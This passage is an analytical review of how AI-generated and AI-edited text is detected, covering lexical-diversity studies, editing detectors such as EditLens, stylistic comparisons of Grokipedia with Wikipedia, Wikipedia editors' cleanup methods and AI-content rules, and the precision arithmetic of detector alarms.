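GPT-3.5 appears slightly less varied than people on the plain ratio, but clearly more varied with the window. Its essays were much longer, which lowered their plain ratio and hid their greater variety. In the Wikipedia articles, length would instead exaggerate the machine's variety. The human writers' education and native language made no measurable difference to their scores. They worked for a flat fee, though, and may have put less effort into their word choice than encyclopedia writers would.

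The model matters too, as the two newest in the table score well above the two oldest on both measures. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) tested eighteen more recent models on emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. They used MTLD, the average number of words a text runs before its type-token ratio falls below a threshold, with the count restarting each time. Every model scored above the human texts in every domain. Email is the fairest comparison because the lengths were similar. The human average there was 101.5, and the models ranged from 107.3 to 149.8. GPT-5.4-mini scored lowest of the models, and diversity was also a relatively weak feature for it in Shan and colleagues' test.

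There are exceptions even with a length-resistant measure such as MTLD. In *GenTREC* (2025), a collection of model-written documents for testing search engines, the average MTLD was 60.0, compared with 77.5 for the human documents in an older collection. A single model's results can also vary with the task and settings. *Beware of Words* (2024) found ChatGPT's vocabulary more varied in essays than in answers to questions, and more varied when a setting discouraged repetition of words.

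Differences in measure and text length seem to explain most of the disagreement, and text from newer models is probably even more varied compared with human text. None of these studies applies a length-resistant measure to encyclopedia articles, where names, dates and a fixed topic force a writer to repeat some words and add rare ones. The evidence that generated Wikipedia articles are more varied is therefore good but indirect.

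### What editing changes

People also use chatbots to revise their own writing. Mindner and colleagues found rephrased Wikipedia excerpts harder to detect than generated ones, but they used only two prompts and one model. Shan and colleagues used 31 editing prompts, from fixing spelling to adding humor or a short story. They ran each prompt on 1,000 human texts with three models (Qwen 72B, Llama 70B and GPT-OSS 120B), asking for light, medium and heavy versions.

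This made 279,000 edited texts, of which the main analysis covers 273,420. They are all versions of the same 980 originals, and presumably only about 200 of those are Wikipedia articles, so the sample is narrower than the total suggests.

The researchers measured how much a model had changed a text by counting the fewest word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer version. Replacing 3 words in a 10-word sentence gives an edit ratio of 30 percent. The ratio was above 60 percent in more than half of the edited texts and 20 percent or less in only 2 percent. Most of these edits were therefore closer to rewriting than to copyediting.

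According to the paper's main text, editing raised lexical diversity slightly (+0.24), lowered entropy slightly (−0.28) and greatly lowered lexical density (−3.10), the share of words that carry content. Each effect size is the average change from the original to the edited version, divided by the standard deviation of the changes. An effect of −3.10 would mean that editing made nearly every text less dense.

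The appendix contradicts this. It breaks the effect on lexical density down by domain:

| Domain | Effect on lexical density |
|---|---|
| Research abstracts | +0.19 |
| Reddit answers | +1.04 |
| Reddit stories | +0.45 |
| wikiHow | +0.95 |
| Wikipedia | −0.56 |

A second table sorts the same edits by purpose, with effects ranging from −0.01 for grammar, the only negative one, to +0.45 for clarity. An overall effect can't be further below zero than the lowest group in it, so −3.10 is impossible if these tables are right. Dividing by a different standard deviation wouldn't explain the −3.10, because it would change the size of an effect but not its sign.

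Either the main figure or both tables must be wrong, or they describe different data. The abstract and conclusion call lexical density the dominant signal of editing, but that claim should not be relied on until somebody recomputes the result. The tables suggest a less striking pattern. Editing usually makes the vocabulary somewhat more varied, with effects between +0.35 and +0.75 in the five domains, and its effect on entropy depends on the domain and the request. For example, adding detail raises entropy and cutting words lowers it.

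Density does fall in Wikipedia articles, but by much less than the main text implies, possibly because the models turn lists and strings of names into full sentences, which use more prepositions and words like "a" and "the". The models also shortened the Wikipedia articles on average, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

### Catching edited text

Shan and colleagues' general classifier, trained only on generated text, flagged about 28 percent of the edited versions. They then trained new classifiers for each comparison and compared them with EditLens, a neural detector designed for editing. The table gives the AUC, followed by the percentage of texts caught at a 5 percent false-positive rate. The last column gives the results for the average of the two detectors' scores.

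| Comparison | Fourteen features | EditLens | Both, texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human / generated | 0.97, 91.3% | 1.00, 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Edited / generated | 0.98, 91.0% | 0.85, 29.6% | 95.2% |
| Human / edited | 0.80, 33.8% | 0.97, 91.2% | 70.7% |

A classifier using the fourteen features is good at separating AI-edited texts from AI-generated ones, but it misses two thirds of the edited texts when the alternative is untouched human text. This is probably because a revised article keeps roughly the original's length, sentences and names. A classifier trained to choose among all three kinds mistook 32 percent of the edited texts for human ones and only 6 percent for generated ones.

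EditLens alone catches 91.2 percent when separating human from edited text, while the two detectors combined catch 70.7 percent, because averaging in a weak score dilutes a strong one. This contradicts Shan and colleagues' claim that combining the detectors recovers the stronger signal on both tasks. It would make more sense to use them in sequence, first EditLens to detect whether a model was involved, then the fourteen features to determine whether it wrote or revised the text.

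The comparisons involving edited text have a design weakness. The researchers set aside 20 of the 1,000 originals and apparently drew both the training and test examples of edited text from versions of these 20. Edits of the same article could therefore appear in both the training and test sets. Perhaps four of the 20 were Wikipedia articles. The method still distinguished edited text from generated text on versions of the other 980 originals, at 92 to 94 percent. The 33.8 percent result has no such confirmation, and there is no separate result for Wikipedia.

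### How EditLens works

In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) wanted a detector that estimates how much a model changed a text instead of giving a yes or no. Two of them work only for Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection. The team had three language models revise human reviews, stories, news and educational web pages, using several hundred instructions. A separate program turned each original and its revision into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then computed the distance between the two.

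EditLens was trained to predict that distance. In the version that *SnapJudge* (2026) describes, a distance below 0.03 counts as 0, one above 0.15 counts as 1, and values in between are scaled evenly, so 0.09 gives 0.5. EditLens receives only the revised text, so it has to estimate the amount of editing from the wording.

Thai and colleagues' detector classified their own test texts as human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated with 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 74.7 percent for GPTZero. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails and to 0.85 on text by a new model, both absent from the training data. These drops are small compared with those of most detectors in an unfamiliar domain.

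Light editing is harder to detect. In Shan and colleagues' corpus, EditLens classified as human 58 percent of the texts with an edit ratio of up to 20 percent, and 42 percent of those in which the model was asked only to fix the grammar. This is partly intentional, because EditLens's training labels treat a very small change as no change. An encyclopedia that allows chatbot proofreading might prefer a detector that does not flag it.

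EditLens can also use particular words as evidence, while the fourteen features measure how varied the vocabulary is but not which words it contains. In the edited texts, "notably" was 27 times as frequent as in the human ones, "consequently" 21 times and "additionally" 6 times. Adding a short list of such words to the fourteen features would be easy to test and might close part of the gap.

The comparison somewhat favors EditLens in other ways. Shan and colleagues took their editing prompts from the EditLens test set, so EditLens had trained on many similar prompts, though not on those exact ones. The Reddit stories in both studies also come from the same collection. But the logistic regression, unlike EditLens, had trained on this corpus.

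Other researchers have since tested EditLens on mixed collections of edited text. In *SnapJudge*, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the measured amount of editing, which is useful for comparing groups of texts but leaves many individual texts in the wrong order. The SnapJudge detector, trained only on "human" and "machine" labels, reached 0.62. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word separately to find where a model made changes, and its totals correlate with EditLens's at 0.91 to 0.94, though the two detectors could share the same mistakes. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) looks separately for evidence of the writer in the structure of the argument and evidence of the editor in the style of its smaller units.

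The best evidence on false alarms comes from Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026. Pew ran EditLens on 490,000 web pages, using the same small version as Shan and colleagues. It flagged about 1 percent of the pages from before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those must be false positives. Pew warns against treating the result for any one page as proof of who wrote it.

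In Shan and colleagues' test, EditLens caught 76 percent of the AI-edited texts and a detector using the fourteen features caught 17.5 percent, both at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If a chatbot had edited 20 of 1,000 articles, EditLens would find about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others. The fourteen-feature detector would find 3 or 4 and also wrongly flag about 10.

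## Grokipedia measured against Wikipedia

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the titles, wrote the prompts and decided how much text to keep. They had no such control over Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on October 27, 2025. The company's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects.

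Grokipedia had 885,279 articles at launch and more than 5.6 million by early 2026, compared with over seven million in the English Wikipedia. Its contents did not change from late April 2026 until Grok resumed updates in September. Version 0.3 appeared on September 30. Critics question its accuracy and say it is politically slanted. Most measurements of its style are of version 0.1, which was online for less than four weeks.

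### Copies, rewrites and new text

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 of the launch articles. Of these, 56 percent had a notice at the bottom that the content came from Wikipedia under a Creative Commons license. Grok supposedly wrote the rest anew. The researchers cut the articles into 250-token chunks and compared their meaning with the Wikipedia versions, on a scale where 1 means identical. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90, and those without it averaged 0.77.

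The notice is not a reliable guide to individual articles. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no notice but opened with the same sentences as Wikipedia's, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

Even the new articles are not AI-generated text in the strict sense, because Grok had more than a title to work from. According to PolitiFact, Musk said the team told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles, research the rest of the internet, correct mistakes and "add a lot more context". *LLMpedia* (2026) found other signs that Grok looks things up. One published article contained leftover text from its calls to search tools, and others mixed up the lives of different people. A model that searches first can supply plenty of names and dates, so the clue that gave away GPT-4 in the ten-sentence experiment may be much weaker on Grokipedia.

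The copies limit how accurate any detector could be. If the 56 percent with a notice were exact copies, and a test used equal numbers of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on the same titles, a detector could only guess on the copies. Even one that recognized Grok's own writing perfectly would be 72 percent accurate. The Wikipedia articles may also contain some AI-written text, since these comparisons use current versions rather than ones from before ChatGPT.

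The share of copied articles also varies by subject. In a random sample of 30,000, Triedman and Mantzarlis found that most articles on biology, computing, technology, sports and literature had the notice, while most articles on history, politics, religion, business and geography, and most biographies, did not. Of 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial, 93 percent had no notice, compared with 44 percent overall. A detector would therefore seem to work better on history than on biology, but only because more of Grokipedia's biology is copied from Wikipedia.

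Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, used logistic regression to test what predicted whether Grok rewrote a Wikipedia page. The page's number of references was the strongest predictor. Grok was also more likely to rewrite pages with recent edits or disputes, and less likely to rewrite heavily viewed ones. The rewritten articles thus correspond to an unusually well-documented part of Wikipedia, so a fair comparison has to match each one to the Wikipedia page with the same title.

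### How much longer the articles are

About 96 percent of Grokipedia's articles had at least as many chunks as their Wikipedia counterparts. Ties are probably common among copies and short articles. Neighboring chunks overlap by 100 tokens, so an article needs up to 150 more tokens to gain a chunk. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that the median outline of a new article was about 4.6 times as long as Wikipedia's. An outline reflects an article's sections, so this ratio doesn't measure the difference in word count.

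Word counts differ much less, at least for prominent subjects. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles, starting from the 20,000 titles with the most edits on Wikipedia. They downloaded both versions in November 2025 and scored how similar each pair was in wording, meaning and style. The scores formed two distinct groups, 6,089 pairs of near-copies and 11,701 pairs in which Grok's version was very different. These are the averages, with "W" for Wikipedia and "G" for Grokipedia:

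| | Near-copies, W | Near-copies, G | Rewritten, W | Rewritten, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per article | 5,062 | 5,125 | 6,915 | 8,983 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 16.9 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| References per 1,000 words | 34 | 21 | 35 | 21 |

The rewritten articles were 30 percent longer than Wikipedia's and the near-copies 1 percent longer. The choice of articles probably explains most of the gap between 30 percent and 4.6 times. An ordinary Wikipedia article may have only one or two headings, so a rewrite with eight has several times as many, but articles with thousands of edits already have plenty of sections. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports the number of headings per thousand words, which works out to about 39 headings per article on Wikipedia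 and 35 on Grokipedia for these titles.

That earlier version also describes Grokipedia's articles as "several times longer" on average, but its own table, which is more reliable, gives a difference of 22 percent over all pairs.

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025), revised in October 2026 with data from September, has the newest word counts. Across 1,000 of the most frequently revised titles, Wikipedia's articles averaged 10,201 words and Grokipedia's 11,785, or 16 percent more. The counts are approximate because they include some tables and markup. They don't show that Grokipedia's lead has shrunk since 2025, because the two samples contain different articles. But *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which examines 1,394 articles, found version 0.1 much more verbose than version 0.2, released in November 2025, so a length threshold fitted to the launch version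 might have been out of date within a month.

### Readability and references

The largest difference in the table is in readability, where rewritten articles scored six school grades higher than Wikipedia's. In the Flesch-Kincaid formula, six grades correspond to about 15 more words per sentence, half a syllable more per word, or a mix of the two, such as 8 more words per sentence and a quarter of a syllable more per word. Mohammadi and Yasseri write that sentences tend to get longer, but their table doesn't include sentence length, so the mix is uncertain.

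The grades vary fairly little within each group, with standard deviations of 1.6 for Wikipedia and 2.2 for the rewritten articles. If the grades in both groups follow a bell curve, a single threshold at grade 13.4 would classify about 94 percent of these articles correctly. In 2023, readability features gave only 63 percent accuracy on ChatGPT's articles. But the same threshold would catch about 5 percent of the near-copies, so it would find roughly 64 percent of all the Grokipedia articles in the sample.

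The software that extracted Wikipedia's text could explain part of the gap. It kept list items as well as paragraphs, and if it counted each item as a short sentence, it lowered Wikipedia's grade. The near-copies provide a check, because they should contain many of the same lists, and their grades differ by only 0.2. The check is imperfect, since the similarity score that put them in that group partly depended on readability, but an extraction problem large enough to produce a six-grade gap would probably have shown up in the near-copies too.

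Grokipedia has about 40 percent fewer references per thousand words than Wikipedia, even in the near-copies. Mehdizadeh and colleagues found a similar difference in 2026, with 21.8 for Grokipedia and 34.0 for Wikipedia. But Triedman and Mantzarlis, who counted citations across nearly the whole site, report that Grokipedia has almost twice as many as Wikipedia in total. Both can be true because many of Grokipedia's articles are far longer than the Wikipedia originals.

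The number of references also follows article length more closely on Grokipedia. It rises by about 21 for every thousand words, and length explains 66 percent of the variation, compared with 40 percent on Wikipedia. The likely reason, as with GPT-4's uniform grammar, is that a single system wrote all the texts. Reference density still distinguishes the two encyclopedias much less well than readability does. Assuming bell curves based on the 2026 figures, the best single threshold is about 30 references per thousand words and would be right about 77 percent of the time.

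None of these studies reports readability or vocabulary by subject. Mohammadi and Yasseri found that Grokipedia's articles on geography, politics, history, business and religion differed most overall from Wikipedia's. Since most of the rewriting was in those subjects, their average readability gap is probably larger than in biology or sports. Mehdizadeh and colleagues divide their articles into four broad fields but compare only the kinds of source cited. In history and society, for example, academic works make up 14 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 36 percent of Wikipedia's.

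### Vocabulary in articles of unequal length

The type-token ratio is almost the same on both sites, and Mohammadi and Yasseri did not correct it for text length. An earlier version of their paper also lists "lexical density" as a measure, but defines it as distinct words divided by all words, which is the type-token ratio.

The ratio of different words to total words falls as a text gets longer. A common approximation is that the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. By this approximation, extending the average Wikipedia article in the rewritten group from 6,915 to 8,983 words would lower its ratio from 0.28 to about 0.25 or 0.26. Grok's articles have a ratio of 0.29 at that length, so their vocabulary is perhaps 10 to 20 percent more varied than Wikipedia's would be. The estimate is rough because the published ratios have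 only two decimals and averages hide differences between articles.

Length therefore hides most of the difference in diversity between Grokipedia and Wikipedia. ChatGPT's articles in the M4 collection were shorter than Wikipedia's, which made the machine text look more varied than it was. Grokipedia's higher diversity agrees with Shan and colleagues' finding for eight other models, and length can't explain it. But without a correction for length, the ratio would be nearly useless to a detector, because it varies so much between articles that a single threshold would be right about 54 percent of the time.

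Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) dealt with length more directly in a second study, *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, which covered 9,279 pairs. They compressed each text with gzip, a standard program that saves space by replacing repeated strings of characters, and divided the compressed size by the original size. A low ratio means a repetitive text. They measured the first sentence of each article, then the first two, and so on, so that they could compare long and short articles at the same point. Grokipedia's text was more compressible than Wikipedia's.

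This is compatible with a more varied vocabulary, because a writer can use many different words but repeat the same phrases around them, for example by ending many paragraphs with "which contributed to" and a new noun. In a separate set of human and machine texts, Hadad and colleagues found that text from OpenAI's GPT models had fairly high type-token ratios but was still easier to compress.

Stopping after the same number of sentences only partly corrects for length. If Grok's sentences are longer, as the readability grades suggest, its first 20 contain more text than Wikipedia's first 20, and gzip generally compresses longer texts better, so some of the difference could still come from length. Cutting both articles after the same number of characters would settle this.

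Another option is MTLD, the measure from *SlopBench* that depends little on text length. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of writing at a computing conference, calculates it forward and backward through each text, then averages the two results. Doing the same for matched encyclopedia articles would replace the rough estimate above with a measurement.

### A length rule that points the wrong way

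In Mindner and colleagues' 2023 corpus, ChatGPT's articles averaged 277 words and the Wikipedia excerpts 383. A classifier that uses a weighted sum could learn from this to associate lower word counts with machine writing. If it compared a Wikipedia article of 6,915 words with Grok's version of 8,983, the difference in length would count as evidence that the Wikipedia article was the machine-written one. Totals of commas, stop words and sentences would probably mislead it in the same direction. A decision tree with a learned threshold of about 330 words would classify both articles as human-written.

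The prompts and the choice of excerpts produced the difference in 2023, and the instruction to add context probably produced this one. Different instructions could have reversed either result, so neither direction is inherent to machine writing.

The difference in readability also appears to have reversed. ChatGPT's sentences were shorter on average than Wikipedia's in all ten school subjects, whereas Grok's rewritten articles are much harder to read than the originals. A detector trained to associate moderately easy prose with ChatGPT would tend to classify Grok's articles as human-written.

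Adjusted for length, lexical diversity differs from Wikipedia's in the same direction for both ChatGPT and Grokipedia, but a threshold set on M4 still wouldn't work for Grokipedia. ChatGPT's articles in M4 had a type-token ratio of at most about 0.57, and Wikipedia's at most 0.49. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would label almost every article of several thousand words human, including nearly all of Grok's.

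Cutting every article to its first 250 words would remove the length problem, but it would also give a detector the least of Grok's own writing. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's text is most similar to Wikipedia's in the introduction and steadily less similar after that. Passages of equal length from the middle of articles would make a fairer test. They would have to come from the middle in both encyclopedias, because a classifier can learn to tell openings from later passages regardless of who wrote them.

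## How Wikipedia's editors look for chatbot text

Wikipedia's volunteers have to judge single articles, usually without knowing the prompt or the model. On the English edition, many editors who look for chatbot text work through WikiProject AI Cleanup, which formed in late 2023. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* traces the group to a few editors who had noticed unnatural writing in articles. They found they could reproduce the style with ChatGPT and began collecting its catchphrases. The group later wrote a long guide, "Signs of AI writing".

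### The signs in the guide

The best-known sign is inflated significance. An article on a small railway station might say that the building "stands as a testament" to the region's spirit, where most editors would give the year it opened. Digital Watch's *Wikipedia publishes guide to spot AI-generated entries* also lists a promotional tone, editorial commentary and grouping things in threes. Other signs include stock phrases such as "rich cultural heritage" and, according to heise online's *Weasel words and co*, claims that nobody can prove or disprove.

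Editors look for formatting habits such as bold type in odd places, unnecessary bullet points, curly quotation marks and many long dashes. Shan and colleagues' punctuation feature doesn't count the last two.

Leftover chatbot text is much stronger evidence. Some editors paste the chatbot's whole reply with the article, including sentences such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or a remark about the model's last training update. Others leave technical markers from the chatbot's software. The last main category is references, which may be invented, or real but unrelated to the sentence they are supposed to support.

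Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing is advice from volunteers, not a policy. It opens by noting that human writing can show the same signs, because language models learned from it, including from Wikipedia. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* reports that the guide recommends looking for a combination of signs. The list is based on "many thousands of instances of AI-generated text", as quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025). Such a collection can show that a phrase is common in chatbot text, but not how rare it is in human articles, and a detector needs both numbers.

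The signs also go out of date. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026) summarizes an October 2026 interview with Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the cleanup project. In 2023 and early 2024, the giveaways were catchphrases and concluding sections. By 2025, they were more often sentence patterns, such as overused groups of three and "not just this, but that" contrasts, each of which is weak evidence on its own. The summary is machine-written, and the site published it without human review, so its details may be unreliable.

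### Why a sign differs from an average

Human and machine articles overlap heavily in average sentence length and readability score. Readability features were 63 percent accurate on ChatGPT's articles in 2023. If they were equally accurate on human articles, they would label 63 percent of machine articles and 37 percent of human ones as machine-written, which makes that label only 1.7 times as likely for a machine article.

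A leftover chatbot reply is strong evidence of machine authorship but appears in few articles, whereas readability gives weak evidence about every article. Suppose such a reply appears in one machine-written article in 100 and one human-written article in 100,000. Searching for it would miss 99 percent of the machine-written articles, but finding it would multiply the odds of machine authorship by 1,000.

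Many of the signs also require someone to understand the article. A program can count uses of "testament", but the word is normal in an article on the Bible or on wills. To decide whether an article exaggerates a station's importance, an editor needs some idea of how important the station was. An editor can also point to a suspicious sentence, ask where it came from and fix it, whereas a writer accused because their sentences average 21 words has nothing specific to answer.

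Stock phrases, such as GPT-4's overused "notable", are easy to count and easy to remove. In a passage of the guide reprinted in beSpacific's post *Wikipedia*, the volunteers ask editors not to treat the signs as the problem to fix, because removing them could make detection harder. Deleting bold type, for example, does not fix an invented source in the same article.

### The broken book numbers

Mathias Schindler found chatbot text on Wikipedia by accident. In *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, a talk at a hacker conference in December 2025, Schindler describes writing a tool to find and repair broken ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Schindler expected mostly typing errors, but the tool also found articles with text from language models, which had made up the numbers.

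The last digit of an ISBN is a check digit. In the 13-digit version, a program multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds up the results. The total must be a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-7 the sum is

9 + 21 + 8 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 18 + 1 + 15 + 7 = 100

so the number is valid. With any other last digit it would fail. A model that produces a plausible-looking number without doing this sum will get the last digit right only about one time in ten. If an article has five such numbers, the chance that all five pass is one in 100,000.

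A failed ISBN checksum can come from a human typing error, so it doesn't prove that a machine wrote the text. The check digit exists to catch such errors, and it detects any one wrong digit and most swaps of neighboring digits. Editors can then look for the book. If it exists and its real number differs by one digit, somebody probably mistyped it. If no library catalog lists the book, the reference is probably invented, although people can invent references too.

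This test works the same way whatever the article's style, topic, reading difficulty or author. A failure also identifies an error that needs correcting, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text. But many articles cite no books, so the test can't be used on them. A chatbot that looks up its sources can also pass by copying a valid number, and a model could calculate the right check digit for a book that doesn't exist. Schindler says only that models often fail the test "for now".

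Schindler then contacted the editors who had added the text, to ask why they had done it. A detector score can't answer that.

Wikipedia now has another tool that doesn't depend on style, called Paste Check. The English edition switched it on by default on September 24, 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026). When someone pastes a long enough passage into the visual editor, the software looks for hidden information identifying the source as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. It then prompts the user to choose whether to keep the text and, if so, to explain why. Pasting the text into a plain-text program first would presumably remove the hidden information, so Paste Check is more likely to stop careless editors than determined ones.

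### Checking the sources

Much of the remaining work is opening the references. In one case 林 reports, an AI-written passage about the beetle *Estola albosignata* cited real German and French publications that were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. Checksum and dead-link tests would not have caught this.

Wiki Education, which helps students and academics edit Wikipedia, describes the same weakness in *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, says current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a specific claim to a specific source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, always found that text that the detector Pangram flagged failed Wikipedia's sourcing standard in some way.

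Wunsch's experience is weaker evidence than it sounds, because student articles often have sourcing problems whether or not a chatbot wrote them. A fair test would be to check the references in flagged and unflagged student articles without knowing which were flagged. Whatever the result, an editor can remove an unsupported claim without settling who wrote it.

### The rules in 2026

In August 2025 the English Wikipedia began to allow speedy deletion of some suspected chatbot articles, so an administrator can delete them without the usual discussion. According to 林, the criterion, known as G15, covers only pages with clear traces of chatbot use, such as leftover chatbot replies, odd technical markers, or references that don't exist or make no sense. Editors must first rule out ordinary causes, such as typing errors and dead links. A single bad citation is not enough, and a high detector score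 is not a valid reason. The article's creator can object, and can ask for a review after deletion.

A broader ban followed on March 20, 2026. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, explains that the earlier guideline only barred editors from generating new articles from scratch, while the new one also covers existing articles. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* reports a vote of 40 to 2. The ban has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, provided they review the corrections and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other editions, under separate rules.

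The guideline also protects people who happen to write like a chatbot. It states that "More evidence than just stylistic or linguistic signs is needed to justify sanctions" (quoted in Dakota Free Press' *Beat It Bots Wikipedia Only Allows Humans to Write and Edit Articles*, 2026). Editors should check whether the text meets the content policies and look at the person's other recent edits. Lebleu's example of such evidence in the interview is five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes.

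Other language editions set their own rules. The Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May 2026, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* describes the German Wikipedia's ban as comprehensive.

Because of these exceptions, any detector may correctly flag chatbot use when the editor has broken no rule. This can happen when an editor writes an article and has a chatbot correct the grammar, or uses a chatbot for a permitted translation.

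### How much new text is machine-written

In the best-known estimate, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran GPTZero and Binoculars on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. They set the thresholds so that each detector flagged 1 percent of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged over 5 percent of the new articles, with lower shares in German, French and Italian. The flagged articles tended to be of lower quality, and many were self-promotional or one-sided.

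About 1 percentage point of these figures should be false alarms, so they are not quite the lower bounds that Brooks and colleagues call them. If the detectors flagged 5 percent of articles and caught every machine-written one, the true share would be about 4 percent. If they caught 80 percent, it would be 5.1 percent, and if they caught half, 8.2 percent. So 5 percent is a reasonable round number for 2024, though the true share could easily be higher.

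Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of 2025, reports a later count that covers only articles from the organization's own programs. Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles since 2022, or 5.8 percent. None of the flagged articles dated from before ChatGPT's launch, so the share among later articles must have been higher. The lack of early flags suggests that false positives are rare, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many early articles there were. With no flags among 300, for example, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

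These figures are compatible with Huang and colleagues' much lower estimate of about 1 percent in certain categories, because that estimate covers all the text in a category, most of which is older than ChatGPT, rather than just new articles. All three estimates predate the March 2026 ban, which may have reduced the amount of chatbot text or led people to hide it better.

### Detectors on real editing tasks

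Most detection experiments ask a model for a whole article, but someone improving an existing article is more likely to want a new paragraph, a summary or a less biased sentence. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on such tasks, using 101,940 human and machine texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The human paragraphs and summaries came from article versions older than ChatGPT. Detectors trained on the task averaged 78 percent accuracy, and those that weren't averaged 58 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

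The same team extended the test in 2026. Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026), in *TSM-Bench*, used six language models and gave them much more help than a bare title. For a new paragraph, for instance, the model received questions that the paragraph should answer, along with relevant material that a search had found. These are some of the accuracies for English, in percent, averaged over the six models:

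| Task | Binoculars | GECScore | mDeBERTa, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the first paragraph of a section | 58 | 76 | 89 |
| Continue a human paragraph | 52 | 56 | 86 |
| Summarize an article as its introduction | 60 | 76 | 90 |
| Make a biased sentence neutral | 52 | 64 | 63 |
| Make a biased paragraph neutral | 57 | 74 | 81 |

Binoculars, which relies on how predictable the text is, performed close to chance on most tasks. This is also a problem for the 2024 estimate, because Brooks and colleagues used the same detector. Their figure probably includes articles that a chatbot wrote from start to finish but misses many in which a chatbot only added a paragraph.

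GECScore measures how much a text changes when a program corrects its grammar, so it is similar to the error counts from 2023. It did much better than Binoculars on four of the five tasks. The exception was the continued paragraph, where the human-written half has mistakes of its own.

Neutral sentences were hard for every detector because the human editors had changed so little. In the English sentence pairs, they had deleted 14 percent of the words and added 7 percent, which in a 25-word sentence is three or four words deleted and about two added. The model's version therefore shares most of its words with the human version.

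Quaremba and colleagues also tested four ready-made detectors on whole articles that GPT-4o wrote from a prompt as simple as those in most earlier studies. All four were more than 93 percent accurate on these articles, but between 47 and 73 percent accurate on the editing tasks.

Layout is again part of the explanation. The version of mDeBERTa trained on whole articles relied heavily on heading marks such as "==" and "#". These marks don't help with a single paragraph, and that version never exceeded 73.3 percent on the editing tasks. A version trained on the editing tasks averaged 89.7 percent across all the English test sets, including news and reviews. However, training on one editing task didn't prepare a detector for the others. A detector trained on summaries averaged 72 percent on the other tasks, and one trained on first paragraphs averaged 61 percent.

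The tasks come from surveys of how editors thought they might use language models, and nobody has established that editors use them this way. The tests also left out the surface-feature classifiers and Pangram, the detector Wiki Education uses. The results cast doubt on whether detectors that score well on whole articles would do as well on ordinary edits, but they don't establish how the best commercial detectors would perform.

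### What an alarm is worth

If s is the share of new articles that are machine-written, a detector's precision (the share of its alarms that are right) is

(recall × s) / (recall × s + false-positive rate × (1 − s))

Shan and colleagues' fourteen features caught 80.1 percent of the generated texts at a 1 percent false-positive rate, and 91.3 percent at 5 percent. Suppose these rates hold for 10,000 new Wikipedia articles, of which 5 percent are machine-written:

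| | 1% false-positive rate | 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written articles flagged, of 500 | 401 | 457 |
| Machine-written articles missed | 99 | 43 |
| Human articles flagged, of 9,500 | 95 | 475 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 81% | 49% |

The looser threshold catches 56 more machine-written articles but also wrongly flags 380 more human-written ones. If editors deleted everything it flags, they would remove more human-written articles than machine-written ones. The strict threshold is much better, but about one deletion in five would still be a mistake. If only 1 percent of new articles were machine-written, the share of flags that are correct would drop to 45 percent for the strict threshold and 16 percent for the looser one.

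The same arithmetic applies to human readers. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models recognized AI-generated articles about 90 percent of the time, and warns that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. That estimate is right if about half of the pages the expert checks are machine-written. If the expert checked all new articles and correctly judged 90 percent of both the machine-written and the human-written ones, there would be 450 correct tags and 950 false ones, so nearly seven in ten accusations would be false.

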